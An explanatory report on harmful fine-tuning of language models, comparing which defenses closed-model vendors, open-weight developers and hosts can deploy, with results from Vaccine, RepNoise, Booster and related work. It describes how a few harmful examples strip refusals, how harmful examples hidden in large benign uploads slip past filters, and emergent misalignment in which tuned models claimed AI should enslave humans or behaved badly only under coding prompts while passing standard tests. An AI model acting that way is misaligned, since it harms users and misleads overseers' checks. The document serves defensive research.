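# Fine-tuning defenses that require control of base-model training

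## How fine-tuning services work and how safety training is lost

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better or writes in a particular style. Many companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that already offered such customization or had announced plans to.

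Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intends it, and they have proposed many defenses. Some can be used only by the organization that trained the model, because they change the model before any customer fine-tunes it. Others require only a finished model and control over the fine-tuning job. This difference matters because the company that runs the job often did not train the model and so cannot use the first kind.

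The developer is the organization that trained the base model. Some developers keep a model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output) private and sell access, as OpenAI does with GPT-4o. These developers are called closed-model vendors, and they run any fine-tuning of those models themselves. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta does with Llama. These models are said to have open weights. A host runs fine-tuning for customers, or serves them a model's answers, on a model it may not have trained. The customer supplies the examples and uses the tuned model. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

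### What the customer starts from

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model, the pretrained checkpoint, can fluently continue almost any text, including harmful text. The developer then aligns the model, which means teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training favors those that score well on a measure of human preferences. The examples used for alignment, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, are called alignment data.

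The aligned model is what a service puts on its menu as the base model. (Much of the research literature reserves "base model" for the pretrained checkpoint, which causes some confusion.)

### One job from upload to serving

Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts claims letters in its house style. It first picks a base model. A closed-model vendor offers its own, while a host may list open-weight models from several developers. The insurer then prepares a file of examples. In OpenAI's format, each example contains a system prompt with standing instructions, a user message, and the answer the customer wants. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used this format in its experiments.

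The service may screen the file for prohibited content before training, and the customer has little control over what follows. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that customers control only their data, and that the provider chooses the training algorithm and settings and can filter or alter the data. Real interfaces give customers slightly more control. In 2023 OpenAI's customers could set the number of epochs (passes through the data). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that by June 2025 they could also set the batch size and the random seed, though OpenAI did not specify the training method.

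Training shifts the weights so that the desired answers become more probable. If θ stands for the base model's weights, the job looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, user message and desired answer of example i, and p is the probability that the changed model assigns to that answer. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the insurer's letters. It has no term for how the model should respond to a request for malware, so this plain form of training preserves refusals only to the extent that the change in weights happens not to affect them.

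The update Δθ does not have to change every weight. A service can train an adapter, a small set of added weights that it stores apart from the base model. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices. The service adds the product of each pair to the original weights. One copy of the base model can then serve many customers, each with a separate adapter.

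After training, the provider may test the tuned model for safety. Fraser and colleagues saw such a test in OpenAI's job log, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation of their safety tests. The insurer then receives an address where it can send requests to the tuned model. A closed-model vendor keeps the tuned weights, but a host of open-weight models can hand over the adapter because the base model is already public. Fine-tuning is cheap. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 for one job and $37.95 for another, each with about 14,600 examples and five epochs.

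Providers do not usually repeat the alignment stage after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues give two reasons: alignment datasets are typically large, so repeating the stage for every customer would cost too much, and doing so might undo the customization the customer paid for.

### Harmful examples and ordinary data

The most direct way to lose safety training is to train on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few examples are enough. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the tuned models 330 other harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5, and measured the share that received the worst grade. They also tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

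| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening at the time did not stop it. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned something much more general than ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's interpretation is that fine-tuning removes the guardrails and exposes behavior that was already there.

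A customer that tests only its own task, such as an insurer checking its claims letters, could easily miss the damage to a model's safety training. When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a sentiment-classification dataset, harmful output rose with the share of harmful examples, while classification accuracy barely changed.

Both models in the 2023 experiment are now obsolete, and OpenAI's service has changed since. The lower half of the table is still a valid warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, though much less than harmful data does, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on the same dialogue summaries. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose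 from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.8% to 2.0% for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council revisited the question in 2025 with newer models. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, without any safety-related questions, and repeated each run with five random seeds. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose substantially in every case. Changing the seed alone could also affect the result. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama run complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. When they replaced the human-written answers with answers that Llama itself had generated, most of the increase in compliance disappeared, which suggests that the cause was the new content or its format rather than the mechanics of training.

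The paper describes its two open models as instruction-tuned, but it links to checkpoints without "Instruct" in their names, so the models may have had little safety training to lose. *RefusalGuard* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA tuning on grade-school math problems, though again the loss was smaller than after tuning on harmful data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a smaller effect, in which benign tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard dense design.

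GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer unsafe requests after tuning on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during tuning or when the model answers, but they could not tell from outside. The result is therefore encouraging about the service as a whole but provides very little evidence about how tuning changed the weights.

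Training settings also affect how much fine-tuning erodes safety training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that larger update steps and smaller batches than Meta recommended generally made the erosion worse. Huang and colleagues chose a small step size for their classification task, and harmful output hardly rose when the training data contained no harmful examples. This helps hosts a little, since any host can choose a step size.

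### Why refusals break so easily

Five or six updates to the weights can undo months of alignment work. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that this happens because alignment acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, a property they call shallow safety alignment.

Refusals are formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing pretrained checkpoints, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Pretraining already makes a refusal the likely continuation of that opening, so alignment can look successful even if it does little more than make the opening likely.

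To check whether alignment really takes this shortcut, they compared each aligned model with its own pretrained checkpoint, token by token, over the text of harmful answers. The difference between the two models' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. One can see the consequence by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into two factors:

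P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

If alignment drives the first factor close to zero, the whole answer becomes rare, even if the second factor is as high as before. Standard training puts no particular pressure on the second factor. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning almost never produces the later harmful tokens that training could penalize.

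Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, because the aligned model assigns a compliant opening very low probability and those tokens therefore contribute the largest errors and corrections. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that early tokens also play a part when ordinary data erodes refusals. This is plausible, since an ordinary training file consists almost entirely of answers that begin by complying.

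The best support for this explanation comes from an experiment that penalized changes to the predictions for the first five tokens during tuning. The attack success rate after harmful training was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. But depth does not fully explain the loss of safety training. The researchers also trained a version of Llama-2 to recover and refuse partway into a harmful answer, and harmful datasets could still undo its safety training, although in several cases less completely.

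How shallow safety training is can depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of alignment with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Narrow training that spreads

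Fine-tuning can badly damage a model's behavior even if the model still refuses harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model began to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after fine-tuning was about 50%. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit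 harmful requests, so a test that counts refusals can miss this misalignment.

Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it, such as for teaching. The researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. They also found the effect in a pretrained checkpoint, so the developer's alignment training is not necessary to produce it.

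Researchers still disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the 20% figure comes from eight questions picked for their interesting results, and that the original study's 48 pre-registered questions gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models are still at risk, and insecure code may simply be a weak trigger for them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which bad medical, financial and sports advice produced the effect across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible.

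The two groups also reached different conclusions about whether stopping training early would help. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Betley and colleagues found task skill and misalignment too closely linked for early stopping to be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it could avoid misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. They used other models and a different test, so neither result refutes the other, but a host would need to check early stopping on its own models before relying on it.

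Checking a fine-tuned model for lost safety training is difficult because the damage is uneven across test questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and standard tests can miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models appeared aligned on standard questions, even when insecure code made up a large share of the mix, so a provider that ran only those questions at the end of a job would have passed them. Under a system prompt about coding, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew.

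## Which defenses need control of training and which do not

Researchers usually classify defenses against harmful fine-tuning by stage. In an alignment-stage defense, the developer changes the safety training so that the base model better withstands customers' later fine-tuning. In a tuning-stage defense, the provider changes the customer's data or the training procedure. In a post-tuning defense, the provider tests, repairs or filters the tuned model. Huang and colleagues organize their survey this way and add an earlier stage, pretraining, for methods such as Deep Ignorance (2025), in which a developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining text.

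Defenses at the tuning stage vary widely. A provider can keep the tuned model close to the aligned one, mix refusals into the customer's examples, change the system prompt, or remove harmful examples before training starts. Removing examples requires only the uploaded file, whereas changing the system prompt works only if the provider also controls the prompt when people use the model.

### One provider for every stage

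The classification also doesn't specify who can carry out each defense, because the research behind it mostly assumes that one company can do everything. Huang and colleagues assume that a single "service provider" aligns, fine-tunes and deploys the model, and that it has both alignment data and harmful requests paired with harmful answers to use in its defenses. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) start from the same setup in *Antibody*, and Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) write in *SafeTuneBed* that platforms "retain full control over the alignment corpus".

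That is a fair description of OpenAI, but not of a company that offers fine-tuning of Llama, which receives finished weights that Meta has already aligned. Huang and colleagues say in an appendix that alignment "needs to be done by all the service providers", but this isn't true of such a company.

The same appendix compares what attackers and defenders control in five situations, none of which includes a host facing a harmful customer. In the closest one, a company downloads an open model whose publisher has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off the model's safety behavior. The company controls further training, deployment and use, but not alignment. A host controls much the same things, but the threat comes from the customer's data rather than from the publisher.

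*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive changes to a model, points out that tuning-stage and post-tuning defenses presuppose central control over fine-tuning, so the publisher of open weights cannot enforce them on people who download the model. Only alignment-stage defenses stay in the weights and so remain relevant everywhere. This distinction is between services and downloads, however, and a host controls the fine-tuning jobs it runs, so it can enforce tuning-stage and post-tuning defenses.

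### Seven kinds of access

A more useful test is to ask, for each defense, what a company must be able to see or change in order to use it. Seven kinds of access cover the published defenses reasonably well:

- Pretraining data: choosing the text from which the model first learns.
- The alignment run: deciding how the model learns to refuse.
- Alignment data: having suitable examples of refusals.
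- The tuning job: screening or adding to the customer's examples, choosing the algorithm and settings, and changing the resulting weights.
- Both checkpoints: having the pretrained checkpoint as well as the aligned model.
- The serving system: setting the system prompt and filtering requests and answers.
- Customer accounts: checking who customers are and cutting them off.

A closed-model vendor has all seven. A developer that only publishes weights controls everything up to release and very little afterwards. A host has the tuning job, the serving system and the accounts, but it has both checkpoints only if the developer published both, as Meta did with Llama 2.

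The table below applies the test to thirteen defenses. "Yes" means a company of that kind has the necessary access, even if no such company uses the defense. "Open-weight developer" means a company that publishes weights and runs no fine-tuning service.

| Defense | Stage | Access it needs | Closed-model vendor | Open-weight developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance (filters the pretraining text) | Pretraining | Pretraining data | Yes | Yes | No |
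| Vaccine (trains refusals to survive internal disturbance) | Alignment | Alignment run, alignment data | Yes | Yes | With an extra training run |
| Booster (reduces what a harmful training step achieves) | Alignment | Alignment run, alignment data | Yes | Yes | With an extra training run |
| TAR (rehearses attacks during training) | Alignment | A further run on the aligned model | Yes | Yes | With an extra training run |
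| Antibody (hardens the model, then discounts harmful examples) | Alignment and tuning | Alignment run, alignment data, tuning job | Yes | Alignment half only | With an extra training run |
| Lisa (alternates between customer data and refusals) | Tuning | Tuning job, alignment data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surgery (penalizes a warning sign inside the model) | Tuning | Tuning job, alignment data | Yes | No | Yes |
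| Constrained fine-tuning (limits change to the first tokens) | Tuning | Tuning job | Yes | No | Yes |
| PTST (adds a safety prompt only after tuning) | Tuning | Tuning job, serving system | Yes | No | If it serves the model |
| Upload filtering (removes harmful examples) | Tuning | Tuning job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe LoRA (projects the update onto a safer direction) | Post-tuning | Tuning job, both checkpoints | Yes | No | If both are public |
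| Antidote (sets harmful weights to zero) | Post-tuning | Tuning job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer identity checks | None | Customer accounts | Yes | No | Yes |

The host's column includes alignment-stage defenses, despite a name that suggests only the original developer can apply them, because many are simply extra training that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do. Of the 11 alignment-stage defenses that Huang and colleagues tabulate, three (TAR, RepNoise and RSN-Tune) start from a model that someone has already aligned. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven alignment-stage defenses and applied them to three models they had not trained (Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B), producing 21 hardened versions. A host could run the same code, but the resulting model might not be worth selling, since training that hardens refusals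 can also damage everything else the model does.

Published defenses that need examples of refusals do not depend on the developer's own alignment data. Developers rarely publish that data, but researchers mostly work with public substitutes. Huang and colleagues name three public collections that contain harmful requests with both safe and harmful answers. For their own demonstration, they aligned the pretrained Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples from one of these, BeaverTails. A developer's private examples may suit its own model better.

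Safe LoRA compares a model's weights before and after alignment to find the direction in which alignment moved them, so it needs both checkpoints. If the developer releases only the aligned model, the host cannot use the method as designed.

Some defenses work fully only if the host keeps the tuned model. In PTST, the provider trains with an ordinary system prompt and adds a safety prompt only when people use the model, so the protection depends partly on that prompt. If the host gives the customer the adapter, as open-weight hosts can, the customer can run the model without the safety prompt. The customer can also bypass any filter on requests or answers. A change to the weights, such as Antidote's, at least stays in the adapter until someone trains it again.

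*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists three safeguards that a developer loses when it releases weights: checks on who the users are, limits on the interface's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require control of the interface between users and the model. The framework concludes that the work of reducing risk shifts to pretraining and the wider ecosystem. When customers use the model through a host, some of that work shifts to the host, which runs the interface.

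A developer and a host therefore have, between them, all the kinds of access that a closed-model vendor has, but they don't have a single decision-maker. This can complicate a defense such as Antibody, which has two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model so that harmful examples initially change its weights only slightly. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider reduces the influence of examples that look harmful, using the hardened model to help identify them. A vendor can design the two stages together. With an open-weight model, either the developer carries out the first stage and tells the host, or the host carries out both.

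### When control is necessary and when it only saves money

"Needs control of training" can mean that a company without that control cannot use the defense at all, or that it can use the defense only with more difficulty. These meanings are easy to confuse, and much of the supposed gap between vendors and hosts depends on which one is meant.

Filtering the pretraining text requires control of base-model training. It aims to keep the model from ever learning certain dangerous material, so that a later attacker has nothing to recover. A host that receives a finished model could filter the text only by pretraining a new model, which would make the host a developer. The host can try to remove the knowledge afterwards, but that is a different defense with its own record of success and failure.

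Surgery, by contrast, does not require control of base-model training, but takes fewer resources with it. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases the defense on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of this sink in each head, once on harmful requests with harmful answers and once on harmful requests with refusals, and called the difference dₕ. As they put more harmful examples into the tuning data, the number of heads with a positive dₕ rose, and so did the model's harmful output.

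The defense adds a penalty for those heads to the ordinary training objective:

f(w) + λ · (1/H) Σₕ max(0, dₕ)

Here w is the model's weights, f(w) is the usual loss on the customer's examples, H is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A head with a negative dₕ adds nothing to the sum, so the penalty affects only the heads that respond more strongly to harmful answers than to refusals. At every step, the provider processes a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals alongside the customer's data.

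This procedure does not require having trained the base model. Liu and colleagues say that both sets of examples can come from public sources, and they tested the method on instruction-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models that other organizations had aligned. They report that it reduced harmful output by an average of 5.46% to 11.42% compared with six earlier tuning-stage defenses, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. A vendor would save some effort because it already has refusals from its alignment work and knows which kinds of request it trained the model to refuse. A host has to collect examples and check that they suit each model it offers.

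The defenses also differ in when they require work. Nguyen and colleagues note that a provider does alignment-stage hardening once, before any customer arrives, while a method such as Surgery adds work to every job. A vendor offering three or four models can spread the work of hardening over many jobs. A host with fifty models from a dozen developers would have to harden and retest each one, and might get only a handful of jobs on some.

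Hardening is static, which partly offsets this advantage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may therefore fail against a tuning job with many steps or a high learning rate (the size of each update). A host chooses or limits those settings and can refuse a job outside the range it has tested, but an open-weight developer cannot limit how people tune a model they have downloaded.

### The argument for a vendor advantage

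People who believe that closed-model vendors offer safer fine-tuning often have something like this argument in mind:

1. Defenses that need control of training protect better than defenses that do not.
2. Hosts cannot deploy those defenses.
3. Closed-model vendors do deploy them.

Therefore, vendors' fine-tuning services are safer than hosts' services.

The conclusion also assumes that vendors and hosts are otherwise about equally careful. A vendor with a hardened model and a weak upload filter could easily do worse than a host with an ordinary model and a good filter. "Safer" can mean either that fewer customers end up with a harmful model or that the harmful models do less damage. If the vendor's model is more capable, a single failure could do more damage, so the vendor's service might be safer in the first sense but less safe in the second.

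#### Do these defenses protect better?

The strongest evidence that control of training helps concerns pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing harmful examples from a model's training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. But this comparison is mainly between pretraining and everything later, including the alignment-stage defenses that vendors are also supposed to benefit from.

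Alignment-stage defenses have done poorly against attackers who hold the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. After malicious tuning, four of the seven defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the same harmful training for three epochs on four open-weight models with six defenses. In all 72 defended runs, the model became more harmful than it was at release, although one defense kept harmfulness low on one model.

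These results are discouraging for open-weight developers, but they don't settle the matter for fine-tuning services. An attacker who has the weights can train indefinitely on only harmful data, whereas a service can screen the customer's data and limit the number of training steps. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, which is closer to what a customer could get past a competent service. Booster's effectiveness depended on the model as well as the attack. With settings chosen to resist the weaker attack, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

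The comparison also depends on how well the other defenses work. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model as an upload filter and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. At that rate, about 77 out of 1,000 harmful examples would get through, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. But a service could reject the whole upload once the filter had flagged several hundred examples, so filtering can work better than the error rate for single examples suggests. Rejecting whole uploads is less effective against a customer who hides a few harmful examples in a large ordinary dataset.

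A direct comparison would settle the question. A tester would run one base model and one set of customer uploads through a service with every defense available to a host, then repeat the test with a hardened version of the model. A large drop in attack success rate, with similar accuracy on the customer's task, would support the premise. Little or no drop would refute it for hardening, but pretraining filters would need a separate comparison.

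The existing literature can't easily replace such a test. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain and colleagues found that over 60% of the 24 defenses they examined had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method used. For much the same reason, Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defense works best against which type of attack.

#### Can hosts deploy them?

A host that did not train the base model cannot apply pretraining filters, by definition. The table suggests that it can apply alignment-stage defenses, though with drawbacks. To support the premise that these defenses require control of base-model training in practice, one would have to show that hardening a finished model ruins its usefulness, that the computing bill exceeds what fine-tuning customers will pay, or that licences forbid it. If a single host hardened a popular open model without losing quality, and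 the model passed an independent test, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

A host can benefit from a defense without deploying it. If an open-weight developer filters its pretraining text or hardens its model before release, every host that offers the model inherits the defense. The premise would still be literally true, since the host did nothing, but it would no longer support the conclusion. The conclusion would instead depend on how many developers release such models and how many hosts choose to offer them, both of which can be counted.

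The field is young, so the lack of good tools for hosts may mean only that few people have tried to build them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited, and sets out 16 open problems in areas from training data to monitoring after release.

#### Do vendors deploy them?

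Vendors' public statements mostly concern measures that don't require control of base-model training. Huang and colleagues report that vendors such as OpenAI and Google began to filter harmful fine-tuning data after researchers published the first attacks. OpenAI and Microsoft also document safety tests of fine-tuned models. A host can do both, so these measures are not evidence that vendors use defenses that hosts lack.

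Testing a vendor's service from outside doesn't help much either, because a low attack success rate could come from a hardened model, a good upload filter, a test that blocks bad models, or a second model that screens answers. Fraser and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o-mini.

A vendor could provide more informative evidence by naming the training-time defense it uses and publishing attack success rates after customer tuning, with and without that defense, while its filters are off. An independent auditor with access to the tuned weights could run the same comparison. If tuning removed refusals as easily from the vendor's model as from an ordinary open model, and only the filters prevented misuse, the premise would be false for that vendor, even if its service as a whole was very hard to misuse.

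## Hardening a model before customers fine-tune it

Alignment-stage defenses harden a model before release. Unlike pretraining filters, they start from a model that already has dangerous knowledge, and they are meant to make its refusals difficult to remove by fine-tuning.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a successful defense. An attacker should need many more training steps to make the model harmful. The model should remain about as useful as before. The protection should cover harmful examples that the developer did not use in hardening, and customers should still be able to train the model on harmless tasks. A developer could easily meet the first condition alone by overwriting the weights with random noise, but this would make the model useless, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues,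 2024) points out.

### Vaccine

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a set of numbers called hidden embeddings. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned an aligned model on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data and measured how far its embeddings of the alignment examples moved. As the share of harmful data grew, the embeddings moved further and the model's answers became more harmful. The researchers infer that this drift breaks the alignment, although drift and harmfulness could rise together for some other reason.

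Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its embeddings are disturbed. The developer looks for weights that solve this problem:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

w is the model's weights, N is the number of alignment examples, xᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢ is the safe answer to it. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to yᵢ. ε is a set of disturbances, one for each layer's output, and ρ limits their total size. The inner maximum finds the most damaging disturbance of that size, and the outer minimum finds weights that produce the safe answer despite it.

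Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which a change to each layer's embeddings would raise the loss fastest. If gₗ is that direction (the gradient) at layer l, and ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together, the disturbance is

εₗ = ρ · gₗ / ‖g‖

The second pass adds these disturbances and updates the weights to lower the loss. At one pair of settings, choosing the worst direction instead of adding random noise reduced harmful output by 7 percentage points and raised accuracy on the customer's task by 19.8 points.

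For the main test, the researchers aligned a pretrained Llama-2-7B and then tuned it on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, some of which they replaced with harmful ones. They then gave the model 500 harmful instructions and measured attack success as the share of its answers that a moderation model labeled harmful. With 5% harmful data, the rate was 52.6% after ordinary alignment and 42.8% after Vaccine. With 20%, the rates were closer, at 60.0% and 56.6%. Vaccine lowered accuracy by about one point on average and roughly doubled the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

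The extra memory was only 0.12 GB, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) calls the memory overhead significant because the original method has to store gradients and disturbances for every layer. The paper proposes a version that disturbs only selected layers.

These results are weak evidence for Vaccine, because the models had little alignment to protect. The hardened Llama-2 gave harmful answers 43.8% of the time even before it was fine-tuned on customer data. After tuning on clean data, the ordinarily aligned model gave harmful answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for a model that had received no alignment.

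### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues start from evidence that safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar work, in which fine-tuning often added only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and removing the wrapper restored the old behavior. RepNoise (representation noising) therefore tries to remove the information that the model would use to write a harmful answer. The developer minimizes

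ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless examples, and keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers to harmful requests. It has a minus sign, so training increases it and makes those answers less probable. ℓ_noise measures how far the embeddings of harmful text are from random noise. α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

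The developer uses the noise term to push the embeddings of harmful text toward noise at every layer, because a model can stop producing harmful answers while its earlier layers still contain everything needed to write them. If the embeddings were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text for later layers to use.

The test was much harsher than Vaccine's. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat only on harmful examples, using either 1,000 or 10,000 of them at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.05 before the attacks. Afterwards, the undefended version scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise version between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise without its noise term scored between 0.64 and 0.77 in every attack but the mildest. Additional ordinary safety training did not help.

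Rosati and colleagues report that the hardened model kept its general ability and could still learn harmless tasks. They claim protection only against harmful examples from the same distribution as those used in hardening. This is a serious restriction because a provider can't choose what kind of harm a customer has in mind.

### Booster

Booster simulates part of the attack during alignment. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, observed that each update on harmful data lowers the model's loss on other harmful data too, including examples it has never seen. They add a penalty on how far this loss falls. The developer minimizes

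f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α · ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f(w) is the loss on the alignment data, and h(w) is the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so a low h means that the model readily gives harmful answers. Dividing the gradient ∇h(w) by its length leaves only its direction. The developer simulates a harmful update by moving the weights a distance α against that direction. The bracketed term is the resulting drop in h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that drop.

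Suppose a model has only one weight, w, with these two losses:

f(w) = ¼(w − 1)²  and  h(w) = 4 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

Harmful loss levels off near 4 when w is large and approaches 0 when w is very negative. Ordinary alignment minimizes only f, so it stops at w = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1 and λ = 5. A simulated harmful update then lowers w by exactly 1.

| w | f(w) | h(w) before the step | h(w − 1) after the step | Fall in harmful loss | f(w) + 5 × fall |
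|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 0.60 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 0.29 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 3.93 | 3.81 | 0.12 | 2.84 |

The total is smallest near w = 3, where the alignment loss is a little higher but a harmful step achieves less than a third as much. A real attack would also start more slowly there, because the size of each update in plain gradient descent depends on the slope of h, which at w = 3 is less than a quarter of its value at w = 1.

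But if the attacker continues with steps of size 1, the harmful loss falls from 3.81 to 3.52, then to 2.92, then to 2.00, with each drop larger than the last. The hardened model takes three steps to reach the loss that the ordinary one reached in one, so in this example Booster delays the attack but doesn't block it.

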